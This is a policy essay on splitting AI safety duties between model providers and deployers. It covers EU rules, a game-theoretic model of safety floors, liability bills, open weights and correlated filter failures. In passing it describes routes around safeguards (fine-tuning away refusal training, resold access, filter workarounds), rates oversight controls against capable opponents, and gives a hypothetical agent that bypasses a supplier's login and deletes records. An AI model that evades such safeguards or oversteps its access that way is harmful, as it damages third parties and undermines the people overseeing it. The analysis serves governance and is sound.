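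Wang concludes that businesses need more authority over their agents, but some of the evidence Wang cites could also mean that many businesses aren't yet ready to use that authority well. In an IBM survey, two-thirds of technology executives said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A Cisco study classed only about 13% of organisations as leaders in AI readiness.

The case for provider control is strongest when a mistake could be catastrophic. A provider may discover in testing that a new model can help design a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Its customers probably can't discover this in time, and one careless customer would be enough to cause a disaster. Wang accepts that providers may need to withhold such a model or keep it away from dangerous tools.

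Provider control is also more justified when the deployer does not bear the consequences. An insurer that leaks its own business plan has a good reason to be more careful next time, but a fraudster whose agent empties strangers' bank accounts profits at their expense. Wang argues that the party facing the consequences should decide. That argument does not support the fraudster's authority over the agent, because the victims face the consequences and have no say in what it does.

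Both the provider and the deployer can stop an action. When a model refuses to delete a set of files, the provider's training has prevented the deletion, even if the deployer had approved it. However, the provider can't give an insurer's approval for sending a claim file. It can make the agent pause before sending anything outside the company, but the insurer must decide who reviews the request and give that person enough time to read it.

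### Human oversight under Article 26

The EU's AI Act divides the work in a similar way for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

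A provider can build a screen that shows a recruiter why the software rejected an applicant, with a button to reverse the decision, but it can't stop an employer from giving that recruiter 2,000 applications to check in an afternoon. As Wang notes, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources in carrying out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

Article 26 requires less than Wang proposes, because a person must oversee the system but doesn't have to approve each action. It also covers fewer agents, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The applicant-ranking software is high-risk, but the insurer's file-sending agent probably isn't, even though it could expose a customer's medical history by sending a file to the wrong address.

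These duties were delayed and now begin on December 2, 2027, for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, more than two years before employers must assign someone to oversee the software that ranks their applicants.

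## How the placing of a duty changes investment in safety

The EU's oversight rules give some tasks to the provider and others to the deployer. A duty on one can also change how much the other spends on safety. A provider may spend less once deployers have to meet a legal standard, and a deployer may spend less once it knows that the provider has a filter.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer compares the first problem to a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. Suppliers could then relax their own checks because the restaurants would inspect the food anyway.

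### A game with a regulator and two companies

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turn this idea into a mathematical game. Suppose a software company rents a general-purpose model and adapts it to summarise doctors' notes. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the provider, the deployer or both.
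2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The provider builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The deployer keeps that level or raises it, for example by testing the software on real clinical notes.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either pulls out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only attribute the companies invest in. Call the provider's level p and the final product's level s. The payoffs are:

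- Provider: δrs − c₀p²
- Deployer: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − p)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the safety quadruples the cost.

Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only part of the extra revenue. Both therefore invest less in safety than would be best for them jointly.

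### One instance, step by step

Let the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is one half, and set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1.

**With no rules**, adding an amount a earns the deployer 0.5a and costs it a². Its profit is highest when a is 0.25, whatever the provider has done. The provider moves first, expecting the deployer to add 0.25, and the same calculation leads it to add 0.25 too. The product reaches 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

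**With a floor of 0.4 on the deployer alone**, the provider can do better by investing nothing. The deployer then has to add the whole 0.4, which costs it 0.16 and earns it 0.2, so it stays in business with a payoff of 0.04. The provider gets 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than 0.1875. The product's safety ends at 0.4, lower than it would have been without the rule.

The provider could not have done this without the floor. If it had invested nothing in an unregulated market, the deployer would have added only 0.25 and the provider would have earned 0.125. The floor guarantees the provider a safer product than that, and the deployer pays for it.

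With safety floors of 0.3 on the provider and 0.6 on the deployer, the provider invests 0.3 and the deployer adds another 0.3. The product's safety reaches 0.6, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3², or 0.21. Both are better off than with no rules.

The provider and deployer could not have reached this result by agreement. If the provider invested 0.3 because the deployer promised to add 0.3, the deployer could add only 0.25 and earn 0.2125. The provider would then earn 0.185, less than it did originally. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device because it stops the deployer from breaking the promise, and they suggest this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

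The table adds two other cases, calculated with the same formulas:

| Floors | Provider's safety | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| Deployer 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.2973 | 0 |
| Provider 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.1850 | 0.2125 |
| Provider 0.3, deployer 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

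A strict floor on the deployer alone makes the product safer. But the provider invests only enough to keep the deployer in business, and the deployer earns nothing after its costs.

With these numbers, a floor on the deployer backfires only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety. If the provider received only a fifth of the revenue, the range would shrink to between 0.45 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets part of it.

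They also let the two sides bargain over how to split the revenue. In their own example, the deployer faces a floor of 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The provider takes about 88% of the revenue, the deployer again earns nothing after costs, and the product ends at 0.49 instead of 0.5. Their simulations gave the same result under three other common bargaining models.

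In a second version of the game, each company decides how much to spend on performance as well as safety. Weak floors on the deployer can backfire here too. In one set of simulations with a floor on the deployer alone, the provider invested only in performance and left all the safety work to the deployer.

### From the game to real duties

The result is theoretical. Laufer writes that the game is not a measure of any existing law or a guide to whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The result shows that a duty on deployers can lead providers to do less for safety, but not how often this happens or how much safety is lost.

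To apply the game to California's companion-chatbot laws, which put their duties on deployers, we would need to know how safe the products would have been without those laws. The largest providers also have reasons to invest in safety that the game omits, such as their own consumer apps and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A provider that runs its own companion app has to meet the deployer's duties. The warning therefore applies most strongly to a company that sells a model but has no app of its own.

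Revenue in the game rises with safety, which is reasonable for errors that customers notice. A hospital will pay more for software that doesn't invent symptoms. But few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help somebody else make a weapon. If safety brings in little revenue, companies do little about it without a rule. Even a modest floor is then likely to exceed what they would have done, and cannot backfire in this way. The better argument for a duty on providers here is that the market gives them too little reason to act.

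Safety is also a single number in this analysis, so the deployer can make up for anything the provider leaves out. That is roughly true of a filter for abusive language, which either company could install. But the maker of a note-taking app can't easily replace refusal training against biological weapons, and the provider can't supply parental controls. Backfiring is therefore most plausible where the two companies can do the same job. The single number also hides a problem with duties on providers, because a law that measured safety by one test score would let a provider improve whatever is cheapest to improve, even if its customers need something else.

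Finally, the deployer in the game can only add safety, so a provider floor of 0.3 guarantees that the product will reach at least 0.3. Real deployers can turn off a filter, strip a watermark from a picture or retrain a model until it stops refusing, so a duty on the provider guarantees less than it does in the game. This strengthens the case for giving the deployer a duty as well, including a duty not to remove the provider's safeguards.

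### When deployers rely on the provider's safeguard

Laufer and colleagues mention the opposite worry in their introduction, that rules for providers alone might give a "free pass" to deployers with risky products. Their simple game can't show a deployer doing less because the provider has done more, since each extra unit of safety is always worth the same to the deployer. The deployer adds 0.25 whether the provider has reached 0.25 or 0.3.

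The deployer does less when the provider does more if the game is changed slightly, so that extra safety is worth less the more of it a product already has and revenue is s − s²/2 instead of s. If the provider then raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.3, a deployer that knows this exactly cuts its own from 0.15 to 0.14. This cancels only part of the improvement, and the product's safety still rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

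The danger is greater when the deployer misunderstands what the safeguard covers. A shop that believes the phone network handles all its opt-outs may stop reading replies and miss the customer who writes "please don't text me again". The maker of a counselling app might see that its provider filters dangerous content and assume that the filter covers conversations about suicide. If it covers only hacking and biology, the app may be less safe than if its maker had known that it had to handle those conversations itself.

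PIRG's tests of AI toys give only weak evidence about this. FoloToy's bear did much worse in long conversations than Curio's rocket, although both appeared to use OpenAI's technology. But FoloToy might have been just as careless with a model that had no safeguards, so we can't tell whether it did less about safety because it trusted OpenAI.

Researchers could test this better by following many deployers before and after their provider added a filter, and comparing them with similar companies whose provider did not. They could measure how much testing each company did and how often its finished product failed. If both fell, the deployers would have saved money sensibly. If failures rose in areas that the filter didn't cover, they would have relied on it too much.

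Providers can reduce this risk by publishing what each safeguard does not cover. For example, if a provider states that it tested a filter only on single messages, a toymaker using the filter can see that it needs to test long conversations itself.

### Duties at both levels

The most direct response is to regulate both the developer and the deployer, as the EU's AI Act does. Some American proposals have targeted one of the two instead. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), a federal draft that circulated in June focused on frontier model developers and did not directly cover most deployers.

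The game supports regulating both the provider and the deployer, because the provider can then no longer leave everything to the deployer, and each company can invest knowing that the other must do so too. Card networks achieved something similar without setting a minimum standard when they moved the cost of counterfeit cards to whichever side had not adopted chips.

The floors are hard to choose. If the regulator sets both at 0.6 in the worked example, the product's safety rises sharply to 0.85, but the provider's payoff falls from 0.1875 to 0.065. With a provider floor above about 0.68, the provider would lose money and withdraw, leaving the deployer with no model to build on. Regulators have no such scale for real products. A provider floor set for the most dangerous use would raise the price of a spelling checker, while one set for the spelling checker would do little for other uses.

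Giving duties to both the provider and the deployer also creates two sets of paperwork, which burden a small deployer more than a large provider. The law can limit this burden by giving the companies different tasks. For a crisis detector, the law could require the provider to measure how often the detector fails and the deployer to connect flagged users to help. Neither company would then have to repeat the other's work or be able to meet its own duty by pointing to the other's.

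### A safe harbour for using a certified safeguard

A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets stated conditions. Legislators could offer one to any deployer that keeps a certified shared safeguard switched on, such as a crisis detector that a regulator has tested.

Certifying detectors would help small companies most. A two-person company can't judge a detector's error rate, but it can check whether the detector has a certificate. The regulator would have to test a few detectors instead of thousands of apps, and deployers would have a strong reason to adopt a certified one quickly.

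The argument against a full safe harbour is that it gives a deployer less reason to take other safety measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a counselling app expects to pay $120,000 a year in claims. Of this, $70,000 comes from messages that the detector should have caught, and $50,000 comes from the app's own design, such as late-night notifications that upset vulnerable users. Better testing would cost $40,000 and prevent the design failures. Testing would save the company $10,000 overall if the safe harbour covered only the detector's misses, but would leave it $40,000 worse off if the safe harbour covered all claims.

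A certificate can also go out of date, as Verizon warned about card-security assessments. Security researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters within days of its release. A safe harbour that lasted for years after one test would protect deployers that rely on a filter with a widely known workaround.

Two American bills would protect developers (the bills' usual word for model providers) in exchange for disclosure rather than for using a certified safeguard. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that the RISE Act, a Senate bill, would require a developer to publish its evaluation methods, known failures and the standing instructions that shape the model. The developer would have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw, and would lose its protection if it was late or acted recklessly.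 Doctors and lawyers who use the AI would remain liable to their patients and clients.

Illinois's SB 3444 covers much larger harms. According to *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*, a blog post that draws on WIRED's reporting, it would apply when a model helps cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer could still avoid liability if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill.

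The RISE Act's 30-day deadline would be worth copying in a safe harbour for deployers, because it makes protection depend on keeping up with new failures. Protection in exchange for reports alone is harder to justify, since a complete and accurate report can describe a weak safeguard.

### Developer liability and the SAFE AI Act

Suppose an online shop tells its AI agent to find out what a supplier charges. The agent gets past the supplier's login page and deletes some records. The shop didn't ask for this, and the supplier has no contract with the company that trained the agent's model.

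The draft SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable in cases of this kind. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill holds developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

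Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) released the text as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself and that safety should not depend on a company's promise. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

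Liability gives the developer a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. An article in Lawfare argues that the prospect of costly judgments and settlements can push AI companies towards safer practices. Laufer and colleagues do not include liability, but we can add it to the worked example to see its effect. Suppose the provider must pay 0.2 for each unit by which the product's safety falls short of 1. With no floors, it now invests 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.6.

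The weak floor of 0.4 on the deployer also no longer backfires. The provider keeps 0.0975 if it continues to invest 0.35, but only 0.08 if it invests nothing, after paying 0.12 in damages. The provider is still much worse off than under the two floors, where it kept 0.21 for an equally safe product, but injured people now receive compensation.

Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, the supplier in the example would have to prove it, which is hard for an outsider who has never seen the training data. As a compromise, Ramakrishnan proposes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the injured person should be able to take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Breaking into a supplier's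 system would probably qualify.

In a commentary on California's failed SB 1047, LawAI considers slower innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits they create. A model that helps university researchers find a new drug may be worth far more to patients than the developer earns in API fees. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received little of the benefit might withhold a model that does more good than harm.

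Ramakrishnan also argues that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, has limits in governing AI that neither judges nor legislators can remove by changing liability rules. One limit is that a company can't pay more than it owns, which matters most for the worst harms. Lawsuits also begin only after someone has been hurt. The SAFE AI Act would address both problems by combining liability with testing before release, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

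Developer liability can make deployers careless too. The shop in the example chose what its agent could access, and might choose more cautiously if it had to pay part of the damages. Under another federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. The dismissal would not be available to a deployer liable for its own conduct, so the shop would still have a reason to be careful if a court treated reckless permissions as the shop's fault.

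The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, instead proposes that developers, distributors and deployers share liability according to their contribution to the harm. An injured person could recover the full amount from any of them, which matters when the deployer has no money. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves, but to do so fairly, a court would have to decide how much of the supplier's loss came from the model's training and how much from the shop's permissions, and each company would have reason to blame the other.

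Contracts could undo any of these arrangements. A large provider can require each deployer to repay whatever the provider loses in court, and a small deployer that needs the model will probably sign. The strict-liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute would void such clauses when they protect a frontier developer. This ban would protect small companies but also block sensible bargains. Calabresi's approach relies on companies being able to pass a cost to whoever can avoid the harm more cheaply. If a bank wants to give an agent unusually broad access and can easily pay for the damage, there is little reason to stop it from accepting the risk in return for a lower price. A ban limited to contracts with small deployers would keep most of the protection and still allow the bank's deal.

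## Open weights, fine-tuning and other routes around the shared layer

Duties and liability rules for model providers protect people only when requests reach a provider that complies. Users and deployers can avoid such providers, sometimes for harmless reasons. A clinic may run a model on its own computers to keep patients' records private, and a programmer may change providers because a filter keeps interrupting ordinary work. Which safeguards they lose depends on the route they take.

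### Four routes

| Route | What disappears | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model | The provider's classifiers, monitoring, account checks and power to suspend | Refusal training, unless someone removes it, and whatever the deployer or its host adds |
| Fine-tuning away trained behaviour | Some or all of the refusal training | On a provider's platform, its classifiers and account controls. On a private copy, only what the person running it chooses to add. |
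| Moving to a less strict provider | Everything the first provider did, including its model's training | The new provider's safeguards and the deployer's own |
| Buying resold access | The provider's knowledge of who the customer is | Refusal training and usually the provider's classifiers |

The first route, publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Hosting sites can stop offering a download, as California will require for some systems that don't mark their output, but they can't recall copies that people already have. Open weights also have benefits, because a hospital can keep its data in the building and a business can rely on a model that no provider can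 change or discontinue.

An open-weight model may still run on a shared layer, such as rented servers, where the cloud company can check who the deployer is and close its account. If the model runs on a laptop, the developer may be unable to detect it, much like a meeting service that can't detect a note-taker on a participant's computer.

A deployer that changes providers gets different safeguards, which may be weaker. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The model's safeguards also allowed it to help develop software exploits. But changing models doesn't change the deployer's legal duties, such as those in the companion-chatbot laws.

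When someone resells access to a model, the original provider's classifiers can still block a dangerous request, but the provider sees only the reseller's account. If the provider closes that account, the buyers can look for another reseller. If the reseller's account is approved for looser filters, the buyers get those too.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot remove

Ansari separates safeguards by where they operate. Anyone who can change the model's parameters can remove those inside it, such as refusal training.

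Other safeguards are in the software that runs the model. For example, this software might require an AI agent to get a person's approval before deleting files. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the software, so a rule that blocks every deletion until someone approves it will still work. But if the rule relies on the model to judge which deletions are risky enough to need approval, a fine-tuned model may stop asking.

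Platform safeguards, such as separate classifiers and account suspension, remain in place when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API. Someone who fine-tunes a private copy of an open-weight model usually controls the model, the software and the computer, and so can remove any safeguard.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Ansari relies on a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues titled "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" A company that trains a model to imitate its support staff could therefore make the model more likely to answer dangerous questions. The company might not find out unless it repeats the safety tests.

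A regulator could instead check which model a deployer is running. Attestation uses protected hardware to produce a cryptographic proof of the model's identity, so a deployer couldn't secretly substitute a modified version. Cloud companies already have suitable hardware, but none of the four large vendors Ansari examined offered attestation through its model API in May 2026. Test reports are easier to obtain but easier to fake, because a dishonest deployer can submit the original model for testing and sell the modified one.

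### Twenty controls against weak and strong opponents

Ansari's September 2026 study covers twenty controls on models in use, from usage meters to off-switches. For fifteen of them, at least one major vendor already uses the underlying technology. Two need a few years of engineering, two need research, and one is speculative.

Having the technology is different from stopping a determined opponent, so Ansari also rated each control against opponents with different resources:

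| Opponent | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Low-capability user | 13 |
| Medium-capability user | 6 |
| High-capability user, such as an intelligence service | 3 |
| State-level deployer | 0 |

Against the state-level deployer, Ansari rated three controls partly adequate and 17 inadequate.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, because Ansari assigned all the ratings alone and nobody re-rated the figures in the table. A second rater checked seven of the twenty controls, but only on whether the technology was ready. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. The fall from 13 to 3 is still plausible, since skilled people find more ways around a control.

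"Adequate" also means only that a control does its own job. Ansari considered three controls adequate against the most capable users, and one of them is a cryptographic signature on the actions an agent requests. The signature helps an investigator confirm what the agent asked to do, but doesn't prevent the agent from doing it. Ansari considered filters on a model's answers, which do prevent some harm, adequate only against low-capability users and deployers.

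Ansari rated most controls inadequate for state-level deployers because they run models on their own machines, where a provider's filters don't apply. A small company can do the same with an open-weight model, so the problem may be more common than the label "state-level deployer" suggests. The ratings describe models served by large commercial vendors, and the study treats privately run models as a gap in their coverage. Ansari found that cloud platforms and model marketplaces could use ten of the twenty controls as their main tools, more than governments or industry groups could, but none of the ten works on a model that runs on private hardware.

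### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models would matter less if they were much weaker than the models behind an API. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, measuring how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in general ability since January.

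The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July study put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the attack result weaker evidence because it rested on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Safeguards barely interfered with the open models in either kind of test.

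The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to questions they have already seen.

A model several months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded against six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

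A safeguard on the best closed models may therefore delay access to a given level of hacking ability by about half a year, giving defenders time to find and repair flaws. But the delay could change, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The best open models may at first need rented servers, which gives cloud companies some control over who uses them, but that control weakens over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

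### Attackers in Britain use two of the routes

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, and attributed this largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

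This is good evidence that attackers use open models and resold access. Martin's article does not give figures for how many attacks used each, so we can't tell which route matters more. The distinction is important for providers because they can try to find and close resellers' accounts but can't do anything about an open model on an attacker's own machine.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A company that installs updates and protects its passwords is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Requiring potential victims to secure their systems may therefore prevent more of this kind of harm than adding another filter at the provider.

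### Why a control that people can bypass may still help

Many people who could get around a safeguard don't bother. Some ask for something harmful on impulse and give up when the model refuses. Others don't intend any harm, such as an employee whose AI agent is about to delete the wrong files. Ansari expects filters and rate limits to work as intended against casual misuse, even though stronger opponents can defeat them.

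How much harm a chatbot's refusal prevents depends on how much would come from people who then switch to another tool. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot to write threatening messages to a former partner. When it refuses, 950 give up and 50 find another tool. If each person would have done about the same amount of harm, the refusals prevent 95% of it.

Now suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a biological weapon, and again 950 give up after a refusal. Most of the 1,000 are curious or could never have built one, and nearly all the danger comes from three people with laboratory skills and patience. If those three are among the 50 who look elsewhere, the refusal prevents very little of the harm. Refusing is still worthwhile because the possible harm is enormous and the alternatives may be less capable for a while, but a government that relied on it alone would leave most of the danger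 in place.

Controls that can be bypassed therefore suit duties that protect people who aren't trying to avoid the protection. A person in crisis is unlikely to install another model to avoid seeing a hotline number. The same applies to marking pictures, telling users that they are talking to an AI and asking before an agent takes a destructive step. Protecting teenagers from flirtatious chatbots is harder, since some teenagers want to use them and will look for a less strict app.

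Such controls are a poor fit for duties to stop organised hacking, fraud or weapons development, because the people it is most important to stop have a strong reason to find a way around them.

A provider's protections can also fail when the deployer chooses a route around them. The maker of a companion app might switch to a modified open-weight model because some customers want fewer limits. Most users are casual and would not have tried to avoid the protections, but the company's decision would remove them for every child who uses the app. The law has to require the deployer to protect those children whichever model it uses, and a regulator has to check the finished app.

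### Rules for companies that modify models

Deployers' duties generally concern the finished product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers further duties for anyone who modifies another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it or building software around it that gives it new abilities. These duties would not apply to a business that uses a model without modifying it.

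Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on chemistry papers to help paint manufacturers. The model may also become better at explaining how to make toxic chemicals, or less likely to refuse such requests. The original provider tested a different version and couldn't have predicted every change its customers might make. A duty on the company could require it to test the modified model for new dangers and report any incidents. Without such a duty, the public can end up with a version that nobody has tested, even if the provider meets every requirement for its own model.

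The company may find those tests difficult, though. Williams and colleagues point out that businesses that modify models may lack the access or information to identify the risks. There are also many such businesses, from individuals to large corporations, and rules that suit a corporation could stop an individual from trying anything new.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers to reduce the risks from later changes. For instance, a provider that offers fine-tuning through its API could limit what customers may change. This works much less well for open-weight models. The developer can't impose technical limits on copies it no longer controls, so it must do most of its safety work before release. A provider that is legally responsible for its customers' changes may also become too restrictive.

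Regulators would add direct duties later, and only for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. EU law may already cover a few of these modifiers. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, which suggests that the modifier could owe a provider's duties. In 2025 the EU's AI Office expected this to apply to very few modifiers, according to Williams and colleagues.

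Direct duties would work best for identifiable businesses that make a model more dangerous by accident. The chemistry company has customers and a reputation, and a regulator can fine it if it skips the tests. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards at home will not test the result or report it. A rule could reasonably begin with businesses that modify highly capable models and offer them to the public, and leave out a student who fine-tunes a small model on recipes.

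## When the shared layer makes a mistake

Companies that share a provider's filter also share its mistakes, while a company that modifies its own model makes its own. If the filter mistakes a question about pesticides for one about nerve gas, it will do so in every farming app that uses it. If an attacker finds wording that gets past the filter, that wording will work in all of those apps.

Researchers call this kind of reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that could rank job applicants themselves or use a shared algorithm. They showed that even when nothing unexpected happens, firms can make worse hires overall if they all adopt an algorithm that is more accurate than any firm's own ranking.

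*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the systems' outcomes more alike. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers had adapted it. Two deployers that build on the same model may therefore fail in somewhat different ways, but two that use the same unmodified filter will fail in the same ways.

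### Ten filters or one

Suppose ten deployers each face the same 1,000 attacks. They could each run an independent filter or all share one, and every filter misses 5% of the attacks.

| | Ten independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, added up over all ten deployers | about 500 | 500 |
| Attacks that succeed against at least one deployer | about 401 | 50 |
| Attacks that succeed against all ten | almost certainly none | 50 |

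If ten independent filters each miss 5% of attacks, the chance that one attack gets past all ten is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion, compared with one in twenty for a single shared filter.

The total number of failures is the same, so the better arrangement depends on the harm. Independent filters are better when the worst outcome is for all of them to fail at once, such as a fraud that works at ten banks on the same day. The shared filter is better when one success is enough to cause the harm, as with instructions for a biological weapon. An attacker who can choose among ten independent filters has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that fails. The shared filter's advantage shrinks against a persistent attacker, who has about a 64% chance of getting past it in twenty unrelated attacks.

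A provider can also repair a shared filter once for everyone. If ten companies run separate filters, each must learn about an attack and fix its own, and attackers can keep using the filters that haven't been fixed. But a repair to a shared filter can also introduce new errors for every customer. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5's filters gave every customer extra false alarms in routine coding. A provider can limit this damage by trying each change on a small share of traffic first.

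### How often different models err together

Filters built on different models are unlikely to be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

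Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have deserved to be rejected everywhere, since every model should rank a poor match for the job low.

Taking a vote among several models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and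 1 means perfectly aligned. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that we can apply to filters. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The part before the plus sign is what we would expect if the filters were independent, and the part after it comes from their correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements. With one method of reading the models' activations, they found a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

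Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses were independent, 0.25% of attacks would get past both. With a correlation of 0.26, for filters from different families, the figure is about 1.5%. With a correlation of 0.36, for filters from the same family, it is about 2.0%. If the same-family filters each missed only 2.5% of attacks, about 0.9% would get past both. In this example, halving each filter's miss rate helps more than using filters from different families.

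The models' actual results support this. By one method, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. By another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse. A deployer that adds a second company's model as a check therefore gets some protection, but much less than it might expect.

These studies tested exam questions, forecasts, résumés and factual statements, not safety filters under attack. Attackers look for weaknesses that many filters share, so failures under attack may overlap more. Filters that work in different ways may have less overlap in their failures, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they compared a probe with a classifier.

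### Who gets shut out

Raghavan later defended monoculture against some of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people remain jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though which ten may differ.

This defence is weaker for safety filters, because access to an AI model isn't limited to a fixed number of people. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, applicants would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. A filter works much like that threshold. If one product wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question, the toxicologist can try another, but this helps only if the other product uses a different filter.

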